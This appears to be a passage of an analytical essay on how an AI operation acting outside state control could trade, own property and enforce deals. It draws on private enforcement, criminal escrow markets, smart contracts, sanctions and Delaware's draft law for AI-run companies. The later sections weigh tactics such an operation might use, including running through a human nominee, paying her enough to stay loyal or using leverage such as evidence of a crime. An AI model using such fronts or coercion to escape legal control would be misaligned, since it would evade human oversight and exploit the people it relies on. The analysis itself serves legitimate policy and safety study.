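New York's diamond dealers are a better-documented case. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. Dealers could make a binding sale with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", and they often sold stones on 30 or 60 days' credit. Members had to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators. The club received about 150 complaints a year, and most were settled.

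The club kept an award secret if the loser paid promptly. If he didn't pay within ten working days, it posted his name and picture on its premises and told the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty, and it could also suspend him. A dealer therefore risked losing profits from the whole trade, not just from the person he had cheated. He could not easily start again under another name, because new members needed two years in the industry and the club posted their photographs so that others could object.

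A dealer with an unpaid award could still ask a New York court to confirm it, and the loser then owed an extra 15% for legal expenses. Dealers rarely needed to do so, but Bernstein's evidence cannot show how well the club would have worked without that option. The system has also weakened since her study. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* describes declining trust among diamond merchants and a loss of confidence in their arbitration.

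### The dispute over the Maghribi merchants

The best-known historical case concerns the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, and these agents could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that a coalition of merchants kept agents honest, because an agent who cheated one member would lose business from the others.

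Much of the evidence comes from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. One of Greif's main examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. In one letter, Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They argue that the Maghribis used formal legal procedures and did business with outsiders. In Abūn's case, they argue, his accusers went to court and accused him of robbing the government, and the traders who shunned him were about 315 miles away, not in Sicily.

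In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) answers that the "court" in the letter was a *majlis*, a word for many kinds of meeting place, and that Abūn feared trouble with the authorities but was not yet in trouble. He adds that the works his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how often merchants used courts.

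The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Greif accepts that Maghribis used courts to register agreements, settle some debts and make misconduct public. They still disagree about whether the threat of losing business across the whole group was the main reason traders kept their agreements. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) rereads more than 200 of the letters and takes a middle position. She describes clusters of traders linked by a few well-connected people, and argues that news could have travelled through these links well enough to support trade with little or no help from public courts.

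Abūn's case also shows that punishment by reputation can be hard to undo. One historian whom Greif quotes concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. A court that wrongly orders someone to pay can reverse its judgment, but nobody could order Abūn's former partners to trade with him again.

### Escrow markets for criminals

Traders who don't know one another's reputations can use deposits instead. If the server manufacturer left $45 million with someone both sides trusted, and lost it if it failed to deliver, it would gain nothing from cheating even on a single deal. With a smaller deposit, the prospect of losing future business would only have to offset the rest of the gain from cheating.

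Huione Guarantee used deposits to run a huge illegal market. It opened in 2021 on the messaging app Telegram, where thousands of merchants sold stolen data, scam websites and money-laundering services, mostly to online fraudsters in Southeast Asia. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, by Tom Robinson of the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Elliptic, explains that each merchant left a deposit with the market, which could use it to compensate customers who did not get what they paid for. Customers paid in USDT, a stablecoin, or digital token, meant to stay worth one US dollar. Lawfare adds that such markets vetted merchants, held payments in escrow and used software to monitor whether merchants delivered.

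At least $31 billion passed through Huione Guarantee, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, the pioneering online drug market. The totals are not entirely comparable, because much of Huione's business was moving money and the same stolen dollars may have passed through it more than once. Even so, strangers trusted the market with very large sums that no court would have helped them recover.

The market was not fully independent of states and lawful companies. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family. It relied on Telegram to reach customers and on Tether, the company that issues USDT, for the currency used in payments. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut the group off from American banks, Telegram banned thousands of the market's channels, and Huione announced that it was closing.

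Huione sent its merchants to Tudou Guarantee, a market in which it owned a large stake, while many other merchants used a rival, Xinbi Guarantee. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* cites an Elliptic estimate that the two markets were soon handling close to $2 billion a month. Telegram had banned Xinbi too, but let it operate through new channels and defended such markets as an outlet for Chinese people facing limits on moving money abroad. Merchants could also spread their risk by selling on more than one market. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles one that sold its services on both Xinbi and another guarantee market.

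Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, after handling $14.6 billion. That April, Huione Group's chairman was extradited to China. In September the United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi, which had processed at least $24 billion, and obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the United States also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. Xinbi condemned Tether's "arbitrary freezing of addresses" and told users it would switch to a stablecoin that is harder to seize.

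The sum seized equaled only about a day and a half of Xinbi's recent business. Losing its channels and its currency probably did more damage, though Robinson expects it to try to relaunch. States have repeatedly closed these markets, but the trade has survived because merchants and customers can quickly move to another.

### When the market steals the deposits

Deposits create a new problem, because the market's operator can steal them. The repeated-dealing formula applies to the operator too. Suppose a market holds $12 million of its users' money and earns $500,000 a month in fees. The operator will stay honest only if its monthly δ is at least 12/12.5, or 0.96. If it sees a 5% chance each month that police will shut the market down, δ is at most 0.95, so it gains more by stealing the money.

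Operators of darknet markets, illegal sites that people reach through anonymising software, have often done this. In March 2015 the people running Evolution, then one of the largest drug markets, disappeared with about $12 million in bitcoin. In March 2024 the operator of Incognito Market took its users' deposits and then threatened to publish their transaction records unless they paid him. He later pleaded guilty to drug and money-laundering charges in the United States.

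His customers could hardly have sued him for their deposits. The formula also suggests that police pressure can destroy a market before any arrest, because an operator who expects a raid has more reason to steal. Huione had a profitable payments business and powerful connections, so it could expect to last longer and may have been more trustworthy as a result.

### What smart contracts can and cannot enforce

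Software can hold a deposit without an operator who might steal it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves digital tokens when certain conditions are met. The server customer could put $50 million of stablecoins into one that pays the manufacturer on delivery and refunds the customer if the deadline passes.

The program can check the date, the balance and whether someone has approved the payment, but not whether the crates in Virginia contain working servers. The companies could let an inspector report on the delivery, but either side could bribe a dishonest inspector. They could instead require both of them to approve the payment, but then either one could block it to demand a better price.

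Smart contracts work best when everything they depend on is already on the blockchain. Lending protocols such as Aave typically require borrowers to deposit cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. If the deposit loses too much value, the software lets others repay part of the debt and take some of the deposit at a discount. The lender does not need to know who the borrower is or where it could be sued. But a borrower that wants $50 million for servers might have to lock up $70 million of cryptocurrency, so this kind of loan is little use to a business with good prospects but no savings.

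Even information about prices can be unreliable. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts, and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings, as the software's rules allowed. Users got some of the money back through a negotiated settlement, and American prosecutors charged Eisenberg with fraud. A jury convicted him in 2024, but a judge threw out the verdict the next year.

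The tokens may also depend on a company. Tether can freeze USDT, as it did with Xinbi's, and a smart contract cannot pay out frozen tokens.

Some programs are beyond anyone's control. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change some of the contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued because the sanctions also barred Americans from using it for lawful purposes.

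In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the users. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block foreigners' "property". The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owned the unchangeable contracts because nobody could stop others from using them. It also held that they were not services, and that they were not contracts in the legal sense because they involved no agreement between parties. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

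The ruling covers only the unchangeable code, and the court said that Congress could change the law. Cryptocurrency that passes through the code can still be someone's property, and governments can still prosecute the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges. An operation that ran on such code might be hard for a state to block, but the court's reasoning would also make it hard for anyone to claim the code as an asset, sell it or borrow against it.

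### The price of trading outside the law

Market prices give a rough idea of what it costs to trade without normal legal protection. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its main export crude, Urals, usually sold for a dollar or two a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. The gap grew to more than $30 that spring as Western buyers withdrew. It later narrowed, then widened to more than $20 in November 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. On a tanker carrying 700,000 barrels, a $20 discount costs the seller $14 million.

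Buyers of smuggled AI chips pay more instead. The United States had barred exports of Nvidia's B200 chips to China, but the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that servers containing eight of them were selling there for about $490,000 each, roughly 50% more than in America. At that premium, the $50 million server order would cost $75 million. The buyer would also have no warranty, since Nvidia says it does not support diverted products.

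American officials have described Chinese networks that launder drug money for a fee of 1% to 2%, while older rivals charged several times as much. The networks can charge so little because they also profit by selling the dollars to Chinese customers who want to get around China's limits on moving money abroad.

These figures measure more than the value of courts. The oil discount also reflects longer voyages and a smaller pool of buyers, and it shrinks when oil is scarce. The chip premium also reflects scarcity and the risk of prison. Both figures come only from deals that went ahead, so they leave out suppliers that refuse to sell at any price. Those refusals may do the most harm.

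Sanctioned companies show what such refusals can do. Within days of the American sanctions, Lukoil said it would sell its foreign businesses. The Swiss-based trader Gunvor offered to buy them but withdrew after the US Treasury objected. Iraq stopped paying Lukoil for its work at a giant oil field there. Lukoil still existed and still owned its shares, but other companies and governments would not risk dealing with it.

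A sanctioned company can sometimes get help from a court that does not apply the sanctions. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Nayara had this option because Indian law recognised it as a company and Microsoft had a business in India to protect.

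The Chinese technology company Huawei could also rely on its home state. American export restrictions in 2019 and 2020 cut off its access to Google's phone apps and its supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Its revenue fell 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. By 2024 it had recovered most of the loss, with help from a large domestic market, Chinese suppliers and state support. Throughout, it kept its access to Chinese courts, banks and police protection.

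### North Korean hackers and their host

North Korea's hackers operate further outside the law than any sanctioned company. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record at the time. The tracing firm Chainalysis estimated that they stole $2 billion in 2025 and at least $6.75 billion since they began.

Victims have recovered little. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive reported that less than 4% of the money was frozen. American prosecutors have charged three alleged members of North Korea's military intelligence service over earlier attacks, but none has stood trial. Plaintiffs have also struggled to collect from the state itself. In 2018 a federal judge ordered North Korea to pay $501 million to the family of Otto Warmbier, an American student who died after being imprisoned there. In 2022 the family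 received about $240,000 from a North Korean bank's seized funds.

The hackers still need outsiders to turn stolen tokens into money they can spend. The US Treasury linked Huione Group to at least $37 million from North Korean thefts, and IANS's *US sanctions Chinese-language scam hub* (2026) reports that the hackers have also used Xinbi. The hackers depend on private enforcement for these deals, and the launderers can cheat them or have their own funds frozen.

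North Korea's government protects the hackers. It trains and houses them and keeps foreign police away, but it also controls their movements and takes most of what they steal. Their success shows that an outlaw group can earn billions of dollars while a state shelters it, but it is weak evidence that a group could do the same without a state's protection. A group that sought similar protection would have to offer its host something in return, and it could not sue if the host took everything.

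## What the law gives AI systems now, directly and through companies

No country treats an AI system as a legal person. If an AI system ordered the $50 million of servers today, the Korean manufacturer would have a contract with the person or company using the system. If nobody was using it, the manufacturer would probably have no contract.

### Contracts made by software

The law generally treats a program that makes contracts as its user's tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A federal statute from 2000 protects such contracts as long as the program's actions are legally attributable to the person they would bind. A Delaware company that lets an AI agent order servers must therefore pay for them, even if nobody at the company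 read the order.

Courts sometimes have to decide what a program's user knew. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused a trading firm's software to sell tokens at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the firm must have known the buyers were mistaken. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020. The trading firm's program followed fixed rules and could not know anything, so the majority looked at what its programmer had known when he wrote it. That test is harder to apply to an AI agent that negotiates terms its developers never considered.

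Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

### Inventions and works with no human author

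Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has asked courts in several countries to recognise his AI systems as inventors or authors. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his system DABUS as the sole inventor. A US appeals court rejected his applications in 2022 because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023, and also rejected his argument that he owned the inventions because he owned DABUS. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine applications in depth.

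Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his systems as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025. It pointed out that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's life and lets the author's heirs inherit rights, provisions that make little sense for a machine. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

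These rulings interpret particular statutes, and they don't stop a person who uses AI from claiming an invention or a work if they contributed enough to it. An AI operation with no human contributor would have nothing to register. It could keep a chip design secret, but it could not stop a rival who worked the design out from a finished chip.

### State laws against AI personhood

At least three American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded a similar list of things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising personhood in AI, and the ban also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects.

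Legislators in Ohio, Oklahoma and Missouri have introduced bills with the same aim. Ohio's House Bill 469, from 2025, would go further than the laws in force. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

The three enacted laws change little today because no court or legislature in the country had granted AI personhood, but they do stop judges from granting it case by case. They apply to the AI system itself, not to a company that takes the system's advice, even if the company always does what the system decides.

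### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that software might get most of the benefits of personhood through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract, the operating agreement. In Bayern's example, a founder forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that requires the LLC to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The LLC then has no human owner but can still own servers and sign contracts.

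The main obstacle is that LLC statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members, often after 90 days. Bayern argued that some statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied in 2018 that Bayern was reading too much into gaps in statutes whose drafters had assumed an LLC would have members. A judge who thought the result absurd would have several ways to avoid it. No court appears to have ruled on the question, so a supplier dealing with such a company could not be sure that it legally existed.

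LoPucki thought that software could control a company even without Bayern's method, because states don't ask who makes a company's decisions. He also predicted that no state could end the practice on its own. States and countries earn fees from charters, so if one banned companies run by software, another would have a reason to charter them.

Recent events give this prediction some support. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that would need no human shareholder, owner or director. Delaware officials are also interested in the fees from AI-run companies (discussed below). But Kahan and Kamar found that most American states barely compete for public companies, though LoPucki's argument requires only one willing government. A more serious difficulty is that other governments would have to recognise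 the charter. Unless a treaty or constitution prevented it, a state that objected to memberless companies could refuse, as German courts did with the Dutch company in the *Überseering* case.

### The company that Manfred formed

In July 2025, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubted that an AI agent could start an LLC there. According to Government Technology, she pointed to the "human touches" built into the state's rules. Less than a year later, a developer announced that an AI agent had formed an LLC in Ohio.

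The agent, called Manfred, runs on ClawBank, a service that gives AI agents access to bank accounts and other financial tools. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction, and cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) adds that the agent used an online form to get a federal tax number, opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet.

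A registration can show that Aineko LLC exists, but not whether a person or a program decided to form it. The evidence that Manfred acted alone comes from Conder, who has a product to promote. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (2026) treats Manfred's abilities as alleged.

The rules for each step also suggest that at least one person was involved. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires one or more "persons" to sign an LLC's founding document and a statutory agent, Ohio's equivalent of a registered agent, to accept the appointment in writing. The Internal Revenue Service requires almost every applicant for a company tax number to name a human who controls the company. BlockEden.xyz says the bank received the customer information that federal law requires, which for an LLC normally includes the identity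 of at least one individual.

Manfred may well have filled in every form, but legally the person whose name was on the forms would have formed the company, just as a founder does when a paralegal prepares the filing. Meow, a rival service, is more open about the human's role. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, published by Meow, describes an agent that forms an LLC in fifteen minutes, but the process requires the name of the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns the company) and a check of that person's identity. The operator's own company then owns all of the agent's LLC.

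### Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies

Delaware may soon give AI agents a formal place in company law. In 2025 a resolution passed by its legislature led the state's AI commission to set up a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial with relaxed rules. The subcommittee's work led to *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft dated 2 June that no legislator has yet introduced.

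The draft would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, a legal person with an AI agent as its manager. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking. A committee that included the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which applicants could form one, and could exempt them from particular Delaware rules if the agency in charge of those rules agreed.

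Every AIC must have exactly one member. The draft's company chapter allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware business, but the sandbox chapter admits only businesses, so an individual would have to form a company first. One AIC cannot be the member of another. The public certificate must name the member, which isn't required for an ordinary Delaware LLC. If the member dissolves or goes bankrupt, it stops being the member. An AIC with no member must close, so Bayern's memberless company could not take this form.

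Suppose an AIC wants to buy the $50 million of servers on six months' credit. Before dealing with the Korean manufacturer, it would have to disclose who its member is, that Delaware does not endorse it, when its trial period ends and how to complain. If the manufacturer went ahead after receiving this notice, it would accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes. The two companies could still choose New York law to govern the contract, but not New York's courts or, apparently, arbitration.

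The supplier would also have to read the AIC's statement of purpose. An AIC has power to act only within that purpose, and the draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in its public filings. If the statement covered translation services but not running a data centre, the AIC might later argue that it had no power to buy the servers.

Under the draft's strict capital rules, an AIC must be able to pay its debts on time, hold at least a minimum amount of cash set by the secretary of state, and have assets that exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. Suppose the minimum is $1 million and the AIC's only assets are $2 million in cash and the new servers, worth $50 million. If it owes $50 million for the servers and has no other debt, its assets must exceed $51 million, and they total $52 million. If the servers' value then falls to $30 million, its assets total only $32 million, and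 the member must add more than $19 million.

A creditor can enforce that duty. Read literally, the draft therefore removes much of the limited liability it grants elsewhere, because the member must keep adding money as the company loses it. But if the member is a subsidiary with no other assets, the supplier may collect nothing from it, and the subsidiary's owners have limited liability of their own. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft expressly requires only the AIC to stay that way.

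The AI agent must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep these records for at least two years after the trial. The secretary of state can inspect them, but the public cannot. The draft also presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can work out, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Under such a rule, the judges in the Quoine case might not have needed to ask what the programmer was thinking.

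Several people could shut an AIC down.

| Who can end it | On what grounds |
|---|---|
| The member | Any reason |
| The secretary of state | Reasonable grounds to believe that the member has broken the rules or the criminal law, or is harming the state's interests |
| The Court of Chancery, at the request of a creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general | Good cause, such as too little capital, unlawful activity or 30 days without an AI agent |

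The secretary of state can act immediately, and the member can appeal only to the sandbox committee. Each applicant must also swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its AI agent. Trials can last up to 24 months and the sandbox up to 30. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

### Arguments over who would pay

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the plan in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, arguing that AI agents will do business whatever Delaware decides and that a legal identity gives injured people someone to sue. Without one, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous systems "beyond the reach of any court". Nay runs Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations into AI systems and leads the state's work with industry on the project.

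Werbach shares their concern about accountability, arguing in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot by itself make sure that someone is identifiable, responsible and able to pay when an AI agent causes harm. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the Delaware subcommittee, told a June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its stock trading platforms.

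The argument about offshore activity is weaker. An AIC's owner must apply to a committee, put up capital, keep records and promise to switch the agent off on request. Companies that already intend to follow the law might accept these requirements in return for legal certainty, but someone who wanted an AI operation beyond any court's reach would have no reason to apply.

Critics focus on the liability shield. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia says there is no overall plan for handling harm that AI-run companies could cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". An AI agent called Luna already runs a shop in San Francisco without any such law, setting prices and hiring staff.

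Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is only trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. But corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to take part.

The shield would go somewhat further than an ordinary LLC's. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, a victim could not hold the member liable merely by showing that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument. The draft makes exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. It defines "wilful" broadly enough to cover a member that should have known the conduct was illegal. It also leaves the member liable under other law for its own conduct, so a company that carelessly built a dangerous agent could still face a claim. The hardest case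 is an accident that was hard to foresee and costs far more than the AIC holds. One part of the draft protects the member, but another seems to require it to add capital to cover the new debt, and a court would have to reconcile them.

The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, also argues that the duties to hold capital, keep logs and make disclosures don't settle whether a particular contract binds the AIC. The draft partly answers this by making the AI manager the company's agent, so a judge could apply the ordinary rules on what an agent has authority to sign. The sponsors, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name. The supplier could therefore sue the AIC, but the AI agent would need the member's agreement to sue the supplier over faulty servers.

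Delaware also hopes to earn money from the new companies. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a permanent new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". At the draft's tax of $1,000 a year, it would take 20,000 AICs to add 1% to the roughly $2 billion that Delaware collects from businesses. A trial in which a committee approves each company would create far fewer, so the financial case depends on making AICs permanent and much easier to form. LoPucki's theory predicts pressure to do this, and a competing state could drop the draft's safeguards.

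On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on the plan's safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his warning that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Comer argues that the plan would help owners avoid responsibility for harm their AI causes. He also fears that companies could use state programmes like this one to shape regulation against their competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026). The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

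The proposal was still a draft as of 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Lawmakers could take it up when they return in January 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in both chambers because it imposes a tax.

### Who checks the people behind a company

An AI operation that could not form a company in its own name would need a front. Whether it could find one depends partly on how carefully governments, banks and company-formation firms check who is behind a company.

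A registered agent is often the first outsider to deal with a new company. In Delaware, the agent must keep the name of a human contact for each company, but the contact need not be an owner. The AIC draft would hold agents for AICs to a higher standard, requiring them to have a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 clients that are not AICs, and to follow state rules on verifying identities.

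When a company opens an account, an American bank generally has to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of it, plus one individual with significant control over it. A company with no human members would still have to name a person with significant control. These checks don't show whether a named person takes instructions from someone else or from software.

The United States has weakened its rules on reporting company ownership to the government. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. Reporting began in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. An ordinary Delaware or Ohio LLC therefore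 doesn't tell the federal government who owns it, except through tax filings and its bank. Britain, by contrast, has tightened its rules, and in November 2025 it began requiring company directors and major owners to verify their identities.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how such checks work in practice in an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards called for firms to identify the real owner with certified documents. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents.

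The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what would make firms more careful. Mentioning the international standards made no clear difference. Firms replied less often to a sender whose profile suggested a link to terrorism, but some still offered a company without asking for identification. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The havens had come under years of foreign pressure to tighten their rules, while American states had no law requiring formation firms to identify owners.

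The experiment measured replies to emails, not whether companies were actually formed, and some firms might have asked for documents later. It is also more than a decade old, and several countries have tightened their rules since. But it suggests that requiring private firms to identify their customers may achieve little unless someone checks that they do.

A company could pass every check and still be a front for an AI operation, if its named owner was a real person who had agreed to act for the operation. That person would own the shares and could sell them or keep the profits. A court could also order the owner to hand over the company's records, and jail the owner for refusing.

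## Which legal services an AI operation beyond state control would lose

The legal services an AI operation beyond state control would lose depend on who knows about it and how governments have responded. It might trade behind a front, such as a company whose named owner has agreed to follow its instructions. It might run openly with no owner while no law forbids it. A government might declare it unlawful and pursue its assets, or a friendly state might shelter it from other governments.

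In the table, "settled" means the entry follows from rules already in force, mainly in the United States and England. "Inference" means the entry extends those rules to a situation that no court appears to have decided.

| Service | Working front | Known but ownerless | Unlawful and pursued | Sheltered by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | Partly (settled) | Loses (settled) | Loses (settled) | Partly (inference) |
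| Limited liability | Keeps (settled) | Loses (inference) | Loses (inference) | Partly (inference) |
| Contract enforcement | Keeps (settled) | Loses (settled) | Loses (settled) | Partly (inference) |
| Arbitration | Keeps (settled) | Loses (inference) | Loses (settled) | Partly (inference) |
| Treaty claims | Partly (inference) | Loses (settled) | Loses (settled) | Partly (inference) |
| Police protection against theft | Partly (settled) | Partly (inference) | Loses (inference) | Partly (inference) |

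### Behind a working front

Suppose a Delaware company orders the $50 million of servers on the operation's instructions. The company's only shareholder is a human nominee who has agreed to follow the software's instructions. The Korean manufacturer reads the company's charter and ships on six months' credit. If the servers are faulty, the company can sue or start an arbitration. If burglars steal them, Virginia's police will treat the company as the victim. The nominee has limited liability regardless of whose advice she follows.

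The operation owns nothing, so the main danger to it is the nominee. Once the company has paid the supplier, she can have the company sell the servers for $30 million and pay her the money, and the operation would have no claim of theft against her.

Under the rule for repeated dealing, the operation would have to pay her roughly $5.3 million a year to make staying loyal worth as much as taking the $30 million. This assumes she values next year's pay at 0.85 of this year's, which makes her expected future pay worth 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7 times her annual fee. The operation could pay less if it had some hold over her, such as evidence of a crime.

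A front that lied to the host government about who ran it might also lose a treaty case. In 2006 arbitrators rejected a claim against El Salvador on similar grounds, because the Spanish company that brought it, Inceysa, had won its government contract with false information about its finances.

### Known but ownerless

Suppose the operation's developer has closed down, nobody has taken over, and the software keeps paying its own bills in cryptocurrency. If a customer refuses to pay, a court will ask whether the operation has the capacity to sue.

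In 2018 a federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected a copyright claim brought in the name of Naruto, a macaque that had photographed itself, because the Copyright Act did not let animals sue. The same court had said in 2004 that Congress could allow animals to sue. An AI operation is in much the same position, since a legislature could give it the capacity to sue but none has. The Ooki ruling would not help, because that court treated the DAO as an association of people, and this operation has no members.

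The manufacturer would want to be paid in advance, either the full $50 million at once or batch by batch. It might also ask a person to sign the order. Under American agency law, someone who signs a contract for a principal they know cannot make contracts generally becomes a party to it. The signer would owe the $50 million personally, so few people would agree to sign.

It is unclear who would own the servers after delivery. A judge might decide that they still belonged to the manufacturer, belonged to whoever took them first, or passed to the state, like the estate of someone who dies without heirs. If the data centre's landlord locked the doors and kept the servers, the operation could not sue to get them back. The police would still respond to a break-in, because the building has an owner.

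The operation has no owners for limited liability to protect. But a plaintiff could argue, as Samuels did against Lido's investors, that people who help run it for a share of the profits are partners who are liable for all of its debts.

Injured people would also have trouble finding someone to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues, discusses AI agents that have no owner. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as needed, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. The paper draws partly on maritime law, which lets a creditor sue a ship itself and have it held in port when the owner is out of reach. A state could similarly hold an ownerless agent liable for its debts.

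Unlike a ship, an AI agent can have copies in several countries at once. A court could hold its servers or money if it found them, but copies elsewhere could keep running.

### Declared unlawful and pursued

Courts have long refused to enforce illegal bargains. In 1725 an English highwayman sued his partner for a fair share of what they had stolen, describing the robberies as a business. The court threw out the case and fined his lawyers. In 1960 New York's highest court applied the principle to an ordinary-looking contract. It refused to award a man his promised commission for obtaining film rights because he had obtained them by bribery.

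Arbitration does not avoid the problem. In the 1990s a man won an award from a Jewish religious court in London for his share of the profits from carpets he had smuggled out of Iran. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award in 1998 because of the smuggling, even though it made no difference under the religious law the arbitrators had applied.

Courts do sometimes grant claims that arise from illegal deals. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court let a man recover £620,000 he had paid for a bet based on inside information, because the bet never took place. An innocent supplier might likewise get its servers back or be paid for them. But a supplier that knew it was dealing with an outlawed operation would risk losing its claim and perhaps being prosecuted.

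The government could also use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against property instead of its owner, to take what the operation holds. In the United States, the government must show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, but it does not have to convict anyone. People who claim an interest in the property can contest the case. If nobody with a valid claim appears, the judge can award the property to the government by default.

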